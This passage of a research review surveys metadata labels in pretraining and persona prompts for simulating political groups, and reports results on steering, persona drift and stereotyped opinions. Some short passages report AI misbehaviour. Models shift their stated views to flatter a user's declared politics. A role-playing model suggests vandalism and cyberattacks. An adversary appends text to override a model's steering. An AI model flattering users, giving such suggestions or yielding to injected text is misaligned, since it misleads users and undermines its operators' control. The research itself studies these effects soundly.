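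Gao and colleagues put a web address in front of the prompt to steer the model. They invented an address for each type of test, such as factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, without trial and error. The invented addresses raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2, and the ordinary model's from 55.7 to only 55.8. Real addresses had larger effects on some tests. On commonsense questions with no worked examples in the prompt, MeCo scored 54.7% without an address. It scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

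The researchers also sampled 4,096 texts from each model and had an automatic classifier score their toxicity. Starting the texts with Wikipedia's address lowered the average toxicity score for both models, but more for MeCo. The address probably affected the ordinary model because web pages often contain addresses, so the model had learned something about them without deliberate labelling.

Replacing every address with a random string left MeCo's average unchanged at 56.7. The faster learning therefore seems to come from grouping documents by source, not from the meaning of the addresses. Steering with an invented address does depend on meaning, because the model has never seen the address and can only use the words in it. A party label made of meaningless characters could work for parties in the training data, but the model couldn't interpret such a label for a new party.

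Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, used only English text and didn't study how labels interact with later chatbot training. Their experiments don't show whether an address would still steer a model after that training, which is an important gap because most people use chatbots, not base models.

### When labels make a model worse

Labels can also prevent a model from learning to infer the source for itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial languages, where the exact rules behind each sequence were known. The grammar had five levels with two possible sets of rules at each, giving 32 combinations. A label revealed which set was used at the first level, the first three levels or all five. Half the training sequences carried the label, and the rest carried blank markers.

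The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a sequence without a label and measured how often they completed it grammatically.

| Levels revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With five-token prompts, the models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely. With longer prompts they caught up, and those trained on one or three levels did slightly better than the unlabelled model. Revealing all five levels never gave a clear advantage.

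The mixture formula explains the pattern. Labels make it easier to learn what each source writes, but they give the model less practice at working out p(source | context). Higuchi and colleagues checked this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to test what information the activations carry. After five tokens, probes on the models with three or five revealed levels identified the grammar no better than chance. By 50 to 100 tokens, most of the gap between these models and the unlabelled model had closed.

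All the models had almost the same average prediction error on unlabelled text, so this standard check would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers supplied the labels at test time, the error fell substantially. If the same holds for parties, a model trained with party labels would do best when users name the party, and could do worse than an ordinary model when a short question doesn't name one.

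The effect was much milder in natural text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with and without the pages' addresses. When the prompt included five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, against 46.7 for the model trained without them. With shorter prompts that had no examples, the advantage fell to 0.2 points (46.9 against 46.7).

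### Addresses for learning, topics for steering

Fan and colleagues also compared addresses with educational quality scores and with labels that combine topic and format, which have 576 possible values. Only addresses sped up training. The model trained with them matched the ordinary model's final benchmark score after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. But the team couldn't reproduce MeCo's gains. Their version scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models or test software could explain this.

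The important difference was probably the level of detail. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) replaced three broad quality levels with scores at least ten times finer, which sped up training as much as addresses did. Free-form topics written by a language model for each document also helped, but less, and the broad categories still had no effect. Combining fine quality scores with addresses sped up early learning, but the final model was no better than one trained without labels.

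Fast learning and good steering turned out to be separate matters. To strengthen a label's effect, the 2025 study of addresses and topics used guidance, which compares the model's raw scores for the next token with and without the label and exaggerates the difference:

guided score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

Setting γ to 0 removes the label's effect, setting it to 1 leaves the effect unchanged, and values above 1 amplify it. Continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts were generated with γ at 1.5, and GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance.

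| Label used with guidance | Health, trained with labels | Health, ordinary model | History, trained with labels | History, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 8.70 | 8.12 | 6.73 | 6.45 |
| Topic and format | 9.07 | 7.66 | 7.15 | 6.04 |
| Quality score | 8.69 | 8.09 | 6.45 | 7.04 |

Topic and format labels gave the best results, although they hadn't sped up training. A broad label may therefore be enough for steering, so party names might work too. But these ratings measure the quality of the continuation, not how much the label changed its content.

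Some of the examples were clearly false. When the label was the address of a medical news site, the model completed "Paris is known for" by crediting the city with the discovery of insulin and X-rays, neither of which was discovered there. With a fashion-blog label and γ set to 4, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

Guidance would also distort political opinion. In the two-source example, support was 0.55 without a label and 0.9 with label A. If the answer is a single choice between support and opposition, setting γ to 1.5 raises support to 0.96, and setting it to 2 raises it to more than 0.98, which reduces source A's dissenters from 10% to less than 2%. A user who wants an accurate spread of views should therefore leave γ at 1, even if a higher value makes the source easier to recognise.

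### The nearest evidence on opinions

Apart from isolated examples in CTRL, these experiments steered topic, style, toxicity or test performance rather than political stance. The closest evidence comes from *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), which trained models from scratch on news articles preceded by their web address, country and continent. It then tested them on questions whose correct answers differ by country, such as which agency publishes the census. A model passed if, choosing between two countries' answers, it preferred the correct one under each country's label.

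Both the labelled and the ordinary models received the country in the prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of labels in training. With 1 billion parameters, the share of pairs on which the model switched correctly rose from 6.04% without labels to 7.78% with them, and with 3 billion it rose from 21.36% to 24.13%. Increasing the model's size helped far more than adding labels, but even the larger labelled model failed on about three-quarters of the pairs.

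The larger labelled model also gained 8.4 points on GlobalOpinionQA, a benchmark built from international opinion surveys. This is the most relevant result for stance, but the benchmark groups opinions by country, so a model can improve on it without learning how the parties within a country differ.

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models with one continent left out. These models predicted that continent's news worse, with or without labels. A label can help a model sort the text it has read, but it can't supply views missing from that text. So adding a party label to pretraining would probably achieve little for a small party with few published documents.

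For larger political camps, web addresses already serve as labels. Gao and colleagues used a web corpus in which The Guardian supplied 0.207% of documents, HuffPost 0.082%, the conservative American site Townhall 0.067% and Fox News 0.066%. They didn't test whether these addresses change a model's stance. If they do, the cause will be hard to isolate, because outlets also differ in style and subject matter, and news reports often quote the other side. A label giving the author's party would be more direct, but few web pages have one. Repeating pretraining also takes a lot of computation. Even the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model took about two days on 32 high-end processors, so it is easier to try adding party labels in later training, on a much smaller set of texts.

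### A separate channel for the condition

All these methods put the label in the same stream as the text, where later words can weaken its effect. Castillo and colleagues separated the two in Mancelle-3B, which has an encoder that processes only the condition and a decoder that processes and generates text. At every step, the decoder can use the encoder's output through a mechanism called cross-attention. The encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so the text can't alter the encoder's representation of the condition.

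The condition is a list of features that the upcoming passage should or shouldn't have. To avoid choosing the features by hand, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally tied to one kind of content. They took 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B model, removed unclear ones, merged similar ones and kept 844 groups, each with a plain-language description.

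Training then worked as follows:

1. The researchers cut web documents into short segments and spliced segments from different documents together, so that earlier text was a less reliable guide to what came next.
2. They ran each segment through Gemma on its own to find which feature groups were active.
3. The encoder received some of the active groups as positive signals and some of the inactive ones as negative signals.
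4. The decoder learned to predict the segment from the preceding text and these signals, and also to predict the features of the next segment.

The last step lets the model use its own predictions as the signal, so it can write when nobody supplies a condition. To steer it, a user blends a chosen set of features into those predictions at every segment. The researchers obtained these sets by comparing example texts with and without a concept, or from a one-sentence description.

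They tested steering on 100 concepts. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. Steering was stronger in Mancelle-3B than in Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, whether Pythia was steered with prompts, small trained adapters or changes to its activations. It was stronger still in a version of Pythia that the researchers had specially trained to follow a concept in the prompt. Mancelle-3B was trained on less than 5% as much data as the newer Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B. Its steering was about as strong as that of prompted versions of those models, but its replies were worse overall.

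Mancelle-3B's main advantage was that it kept most of its concept score when an adversary tried to cancel the steering by adding text to the user's instruction. The prompted Qwen and SmolLM3 models lost most of theirs, and the specially trained Pythia fell in between. A smaller Mancelle model also resisted the attack better than an ordinary model of nearly the same size trained on the same data with the same recipe, which is good evidence that the separate channel, not the training data, was responsible.

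The protection covers only attempts to influence the model through text. Directly changing the model's internal activations weakened the steering about as much as it did in other models. The model's predictions of its own next features still depend on the text, so an attacker might be able to manipulate them too, although Castillo and colleagues expect this would require access to the model's internals.

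Labelling also takes a lot of computation. The team trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times, and they blame this repetition for slightly lower scores than Pythia's on most general benchmarks. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

For political stance, a separate channel could stop a long, one-sided conversation from changing which party the model is supposed to represent, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model gives that party's answer. The concept score measures whether an idea is present, and the idea of a wealth tax is as clearly present in an attack on one as in a defence. To steer stance, the 844 feature groups would have to distinguish supporting a policy from merely discussing it, and Castillo and colleagues did not test whether they do.

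## Describing the speaker in the prompt

A persona prompt takes seconds to write, but the model has to fill in whatever the prompt doesn't specify.

### The parts of a persona

A role label names the speaker's group, as in "You are an SVP voter". Demographic facts give the speaker's age, job or region, and stated values give the speaker's priorities. A biography connects demographic facts into a life story. Sample answers show how the speaker has responded to other questions. An instruction to stay in role tells the model not to add an assistant's caveats. The table builds up one invented persona from these parts.

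| Level of detail | Text of the prompt | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "You are an SVP voter." | Role label |
| Profile | "You are a 58-year-old dairy farmer from the canton of Bern who votes SVP. You value self-reliance and Swiss independence." | Adds demographic facts and stated values |
| Portrait | The profile, followed by: "You took over the farm from your father and have watched two neighbours give up theirs. You have said that Switzerland should not join the EU and that the state should not cut farm subsidies. Answer as this person, and do not mention that you are an AI." | Adds a biography, sample answers and an instruction to stay in role |

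With only the label, the answer depends on what the model learned about SVP voters in training. The portrait already contains part of the answer. If the next question is about closer ties with the EU, the model mainly has to extend a position stated in the portrait, so a good answer is weak evidence that it learned about the party in training.

The portrait also changes the target from a party's voters to one farmer, who may defend subsidies that other SVP voters would cut. To represent the party's voters, a researcher would need many portraits, in the same proportions as the real electorate.

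Stated political views seem to matter more than demographic facts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of the user, rather than a role to play, and found that a stated ideology predicted the model's stance far better than race, gender, age or education. But a bare ideological label can be too vague. *Political Plasticity* (2026) cites earlier work in which the labels "left-wing" and "right-wing" often had inconsistent effects.

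A model does not always use the information it receives. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave partisan personas a briefing, but the answers followed the model's stereotype of the persona instead. Gemini, for example, relied on the stereotype that partisans favour their own side. The study calls this self-sycophancy because the model conforms to its own picture of the persona.

### From survey respondents to personas

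Much of this work started as an attempt to simulate surveys. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) described real survey respondents to GPT-3, including their social identities and political beliefs, and had the model predict their answers to other questions. Researchers now call such simulated respondents silicon samples. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) note in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that supporters see the method as a cheap way to measure public opinion. Critics doubt that it works for populations that are rare in the training data.

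In the same year, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of American survey respondents. Models trained on human feedback gave answers disproportionately close to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. According to the summary in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, telling a model to answer as a member of another demographic group did surprisingly little to correct this.

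The two findings are compatible because a description that includes someone's political beliefs provides much of the information needed to predict their answer to another political question, while a demographic label provides very little.

### Nine ways to write the same persona

The wording of a prompt matters even when its content is fixed. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed prompts from 47 earlier papers and found three common ways of assigning a role. The prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or present an interview in which the interviewee states her identity. They also found three ways of conveying the identity: a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", an ordinary description, or category labels ("a person of gender 'female'").

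The researchers tested all nine combinations on five open models. In one task, the models answered 100 questions from American surveys as members of eight groups defined by race and gender. The score was the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move between answers, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the group's. Zero is a perfect match, and random answers scored 0.25.

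With an ordinary description, the best model, OLMo-2-7B, scored 0.14 when the prompt addressed it directly and 0.12 in the interview format. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt format. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random answers, although they were among the largest models tested. In 88% of cases, Llama gave a single option a probability above 0.999. It was good at finding the majority's opinion but did not reproduce the spread of opinions.

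Wording had a much larger effect when the models wrote freely. All the prompts were in English, but when an ordinary description addressed OLMo-2-32B directly and asked it to describe itself as a Hispanic persona, 72.2% of its texts were in another language. The share rose to 98.8% with the third-person version and fell to zero with the interview format.

Lutz and colleagues recommend the interview format. It would be easy to adapt to politics by having the interviewee name a party, but they tested only race and gender, so the benefit might not carry over. They also kept the answer options in a fixed order, which can influence a model's choice.

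### Stronger personas and unrequested changes

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* tested openly political personas on seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Twelve personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths, and a thirteenth condition had no persona. Each model answered 70 questions ten times per condition, for 63,700 answers in all.

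The persona accounted for about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in scores on an axis from tradition to progress, while differences between models accounted for less than 3% of either. These figures partly reflect the design, because the personas were meant to be as different as possible. In a study the audit cites, which kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variance. The length of the personas does not explain their effect, at least for DeepSeek. A neutral persona as long as the strongest political ones moved its scores by only 3.9 points on scales from 0 to 100, compared with an average of 37.8 for the political ones.

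The next table shows the averages for the strongest persona in each direction.

| Persona | Distance moved from the default | Distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

Right-wing economic instructions move models further than left-wing ones do. Most models start on the left, so a model given a left-wing persona has less distance to cover and ends up closer to its target. A claim that models are "easier to steer to the right" may therefore reflect only where they started.

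More forceful wording did not always produce a more extreme position. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers with the revolutionary persona than with the middle-strength one. Neutral answers fell from 37.93% without a persona to 1.92% with the revolutionary one, so a shift towards neutrality doesn't explain the result. Safety training could have limited how extreme the answers were. The questionnaire might also be responsible, since a revolutionary who regards all private wealth as theft could reject a moderate tax reform that a social democrat would support.

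A persona can also change a model's views on topics the persona doesn't mention. In a follow-up test, four personas stated a position on the economy and on government authority but not on tradition or progress. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved every model to the traditional side, with scores between 20.4 and 39.0, where 50 is the midpoint. With the other three personas, including the authoritarian left-wing one, every model stayed above 60. The models seem to add opinions commonly associated with the stated ones, although the questionnaire may also link the axes. The accuracy of these additions depends on how often real people hold those views together, but the audit didn't include real people for comparison.

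The models also tended to change their answers on the same questions. With the strongest authoritarian persona, the average rank correlation between the models' shifts was 0.79. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, because all seven can reproduce the same stereotype.

### One sentence of partisanship

*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* used much shorter personas. Six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to endorse a text as a "typical", "left-leaning" or "right-leaning" social media user. The texts included 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine. Half used a persuasion technique: a slogan, name-calling, loaded language or an appeal to fear.

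| Persona | Tweets without persuasion techniques | Tweets with persuasion techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The two partisan personas rated plain tweets nearly identically. Their ratings differed by about one point for tweets with persuasion techniques, because every persona except the right-leaning one rated those tweets lower. The corresponding gap for news articles was only half a point.

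The label clearly changed the models' answers. This could mean that the models portray right-wing users as more receptive to propaganda, but the two sets of tweets may also differ in which side of the war they take. The study had no ratings from real left-wing and right-wing users, so it does not show that the label made the answers more faithful.

### Asking about the group instead of speaking for it

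A researcher who needs only a group's average view can ask the model to estimate it instead of having the model role-play. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. The correct percentages came from at least 50 members of each group, who had judged the same 120 comments for themselves.

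The researchers split the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias (the average error), V is the variance of single estimates around their average, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows.

Suppose that 40% of a group finds a comment toxic. A single member's yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and averaging four independent members reduces this to 0.06. A model that always answers 60% has no variance and a squared bias of 0.04, so its expected squared error is lower than that of the four members, even though it is wrong by 20 percentage points. An average of seven members is more accurate than the model. Asking the model again doesn't help, because its bias stays the same.

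In the experiment, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as averaging three to five people's own judgments, so it wouldn't match a proper survey. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made the estimate worse. The model drifted into applying its own definition of toxicity instead of predicting how many people would object.

For party research, the equivalent question would be "What percentage of SVP voters support this proposal?" On a yes-or-no issue, that percentage gives the whole distribution of answers, so an accurate estimate would account for the dissenters that a single persona tends to leave out. However, Amin and colleagues studied only toxicity and conversational safety, and they warn against extending the result to political orientation without testing it.

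### What a party's name contributes

When a prompt contains only a party's name, its success depends on how much the model has learned about that party. The evidence on this is mixed. Atkinson and Saproza cite earlier work in which off-the-shelf models were poor at placing German parties, measured against the parties' own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice application.

Their own test of this knowledge was more practical. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to them. Gemini then had to recommend a party, which meant supplying the parties' positions itself. The benchmark used positions from an expert survey and chose the party with the highest score:

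congruence = −Σ w · |x − z|

In this formula, x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position and w is the issue's importance to the voter. A score of zero means complete agreement.

Gemini matched the benchmark's recommendation for just under 70% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the benchmark did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Some of the mismatches may come from how Gemini weighed the issues rather than from wrong beliefs about the parties, so 70% isn't a direct measure of its knowledge. Gemini could also match the benchmark without knowing the party's exact position on each issue.

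Naming a large, well-documented party is probably enough to get the general direction of its stance right. The Swiss results with GPT-4 support this, at least for fixed answer options. Relying on the name alone is riskier for a small party, or for the exact strength of a commitment. A model without web search also lacks information about promises a party made after the model's training data ended.

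### "You are a conservative" and "I am a conservative"

The prompt "You are a conservative" assigns the model a role, so a good answer resembles what conservatives say. "I am a conservative" describes the user, and the model is still the assistant. If the model's own stated position then moves to the right, it may be flattering the user (known as sycophancy) rather than playing a role, though both prompts can produce the same sentence.

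Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) compared the two wordings on environmental attitudes in *Greener Than Humans?*. The roles included a chief financial officer and an employee of an environmental charity. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 10 on both emotional concern and beliefs about environmental issues, and measured how far the role moved the model from its default. They also compared the models with five types of attitude, from "committed" to "populist opposition", that they had identified in a 2024 survey of 2,552 Germans.

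| Model | Shift after "You are..." | Shift after "I am..." | Average distance from the real groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 2.25 |

Claude's answers shifted more when the user claimed the role than when the prompt assigned it, while the other two models showed the opposite pattern. All three models' answers differed from the real groups' answers by about two points, which is as large as most of the shifts. The last column is also hard to interpret because its prompts began with "I am", so it shows how a model answers a committed environmentalist, which may differ from how it would portray one.

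In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison with German politicians and 418 statements from a voting advice application. "I am" and "You are" prompts shifted the answers in similar ways. For example, introducing the user as Friedrich Merz, the leader of the conservative parliamentary group, raised agreement with his party by 8.7 percentage points. The researchers interpret such shifts as steerability, not sycophancy. But similar results from both wordings don't establish which it is, since the model may treat any political identity in the prompt as a cue for its answer.

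A better test gives the model and the user different identities. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) assigns the model a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and separately varies the user's identity and stated opinion. If a model with a conservative persona gives liberal answers to a liberal user, the user's identity has overridden the persona. Researchers who want to portray a group should therefore put the persona in the system prompt without describing the user, then check whether the answers stay the same for a user with opposing views.

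### Long conversations, counterarguments and irrelevant text

In most of these tests, the model answers one question at a time, but a chatbot has to keep its persona for a whole conversation. Persona drift occurs when a model gradually moves away from its assigned character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) both cite a 2024 experiment in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 talked to itself and drifted significantly within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, one proposed cause is that the system prompt receives less of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

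*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking a model the same questions about its persona before every turn. It asks them in a separate call, so the questions and answers never enter the conversation. Drift is the distance between the embeddings of the new and original answers. Like other embedding-based scores, this one can miss a reversed stance.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the model's internal activations. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the average across all characters from the average for ordinary assistant replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how strongly the model is behaving as its default assistant.

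They then tracked conversations of up to 15 turns without assigning a persona. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend heavily on what the user has just said, not only on the length of the conversation.

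With an assigned political persona, the opposite danger is that the model slides back into the assistant. If the same pattern holds, one practical request, such as asking the SVP farmer to format a table, could weaken the role. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, but they did show that pushing a model's activations towards the assistant can weaken a persona. Llama 3.3 70B, playing an eco-extremist, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, but with this push it suggested boycotts and complaints to regulators instead.

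Fine-tuning may make a persona last longer. *Point of Order* (2025) measured how accurately a classifier could identify the speaker of each turn in simulated civic meetings. This accuracy changed between early and late turns by an average of 0.128 for models given only a persona prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users tried to change a model's stance over five turns of counterarguments. The models became more receptive as the debate went on, and they accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones. This was true even when both defended the same position, for instance when one opposed a tax rise because it burdens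 workers and the other because it expands the state. The models had no persona, so the results don't show how well an assigned one would hold up, but they suggest that a test with opponents from only one side could be misleading.

Text that has nothing to do with politics can also change a model's stance. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement of the Political Compass Test. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had modified to stop it from refusing requests, and used 40 combinations of wording for each article.

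| Wikipedia article | Economic shift (positive = right) | Social shift (positive = authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +3.01 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −0.57 |
| Table | +1.19 | +0.33 |
| Classical music | +1.01 | +0.79 |
| Jazz | +0.07 | −0.17 |

A paragraph about tables moved the economic score almost as far as one about Obama, though in the opposite direction. Paragraphs about objects had little effect on Mistral 7B, so the problem varies between models, and larger ones may be less affected.

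Some of the replies suggest that this happened because the model treated any description in the prompt as a persona. After reading about Trump, it imitated him, and after reading about heavy metal, it wrote "As a metalhead". It also introduced itself as a sink. The same could happen with the incidental details of a biography, so a researcher who says that the SVP voter runs a dairy farm should check whether the answers change if the voter runs a bakery instead.

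## Stereotypes, unusual combinations of views and lost variety

Models tend to give a persona the views that usually go with its label, so a liberal persona may also get typically liberal opinions on guns, immigration and the army. Real people's views are more mixed. Liu and colleagues calculated from a Pew survey that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

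A model can also get such people wrong when the prompt states their unusual view outright. Liu and colleagues call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely among real people. For example, a liberal who favours higher military spending is an incongruous persona, while one who favours cuts is congruous.

### Liberals who want a larger military

The 2024 experiment used three pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, men and women, and Black and white Americans. For each pair, the researchers took 20 divisive stances from Pew's surveys, each held by 25% to 75% of respondents, so none of the "unusual" views was a fringe opinion. They combined each stance with the group that tends to hold it, the opposite group, and no group.

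GPT-3.5 and six versions of Llama 2 wrote 50 statements for each persona, 105,000 in total. The table gives the average share of statements that supported the stance in the prompt.

| Topic | Stance with no group | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Across the three topics, the average gap between congruous and incongruous personas was 9.7 percentage points. The gap was much larger for politics, where almost a quarter of the statements written for incongruous personas supported the opposite of the stance in the prompt. The column with no group shows that the models could argue for these stances well, so the label must have caused the drop. Even GPT-3.5, which scored 100% with congruous political personas, fell to 83.5% with incongruous ones, and the weakest model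 fell from 90.0% to 63.8%. Gaps also tended to be larger for stances that divided the two groups more sharply.

Training on human feedback made the models easier to steer but narrowed what they wrote. Llama 2 models fine-tuned only on example answers scored 81.1% on stances with no group, while those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scored 90.3%. The improvement was greatest for stances typical of liberals and women. Semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of statements written for the same persona, fell by up to 58.2%.

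That largest figure is hard to attribute to RLHF alone, because the models also differ in size and training data. Tulu 2, a family of models built on Llama 2, allows a cleaner comparison. Its versions trained to prefer one answer over another were less diverse than the versions without that training, by 11% at 70 billion parameters and 17% at 7 billion. Preference training therefore probably reduces variety, but by less than the largest figure.

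Statements from incongruous personas used less exaggerated group language than those from congruous personas (an average caricature score of 0.114, against 0.146), but they were also slightly less varied. A detailed persona can therefore sound less stereotyped and still revert to stereotypical opinions.

Multiple-choice questions would not have revealed this, because the side a model chose on a survey question was the side it argued more reliably in only 51.5% of cases, barely better than chance. The experiment was limited in that it reduced every issue to two sides and tested single statements, not conversations.

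### A party split 60 to 40

Suppose 60 of a party's 100 members support a proposal and 40 oppose it, and a model speaking as a member always supports it. The model gives the majority's answer but misrepresents the 40 opponents and overstates support by 40 percentage points.

A model can match a group's average rating exactly and still misrepresent its members. If 60 members of a party rate a proposal 10 out of 10 and the other 40 rate it 0, the average is 6. A model that answers 6 every time matches that average but portrays every member as mildly in favor, a view none of them holds.

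Portraying parties as united also exaggerates the differences between them. If the first party splits 60 to 40 in favour and a second party of the same size splits 40 to 60, overall support is 50%. Counting support as 1 and opposition as 0, the total variance of the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each party's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between parties is 0.1² = 0.01. Party membership therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25 = 4% of the variance in answers. If a model portrays everyone in the first party as in favour and everyone in the second as against, party membership explains 100%.

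Reproducing the 60–40 split on every issue doesn't solve the problem either. The next table shows two unrelated proposals, each supported by 60% of the first party.

| Position | Real members, if their two views are independent | Model that sorts members into two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Supports both proposals | 36 | 60 |
| Supports only the first | 24 | 0 |
| Supports only the second | 24 | 0 |
| Opposes both | 16 | 40 |

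Both columns show 60% support for each proposal, so comparing these percentages would not reveal an error. Yet 48 real members have mixed views, while none of the model's simulated members do.

### The same pattern in newer models

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the 2024 experiment and tested small open models. Versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral received backstories based on respondents to Pew's panel and had to predict those respondents' answers, including the atypical ones. With only a prompt, all three scored exactly 13.8% on political questions, which suggests that they may have given the same answers regardless of the persona.

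Chu and colleagues then trained the models on respondents' answers. Part of the training moved the model's internal representation of the persona closer to the correct answer and further from the wrong ones. Accuracy on politics rose to 48.4% for Llama and 47.2% for Mistral, while Qwen's results varied too much between runs to show a clear gain. But these scores combine typical and untypical respondents. The study's main comparison of the two groups measures word overlap and variety of vocabulary in free text, and neither measure can detect a reversed stance.

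Newer models clearly bundle opinions. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 answer three American surveys using descriptions of real respondents. Each description gave the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. GPT-6.1-Sol answered only one of the surveys, which covers climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The table shows each model's result on that survey divided by the human result, so 1 would be a perfect match.

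| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between views on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of views within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol did worst on every measure. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have encouraged it to be consistent, so the comparison between models isn't entirely fair. But all three models made the same kinds of error. Bang and colleagues relate these errors to the political scientist Philip Converse's classic argument that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged have a consistent ideology. The models simulate a public in which almost everyone has a consistent ideology.

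The two-camp problem from the table above remained after the researchers adjusted Gemma's answers to match each party's real distribution on every question. The correlations between the adjusted answers still differed from the human ones by 2.64 on the study's error measure, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found similar exaggeration in two Claude and two Llama models. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real Americans and up to 67% for the models. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

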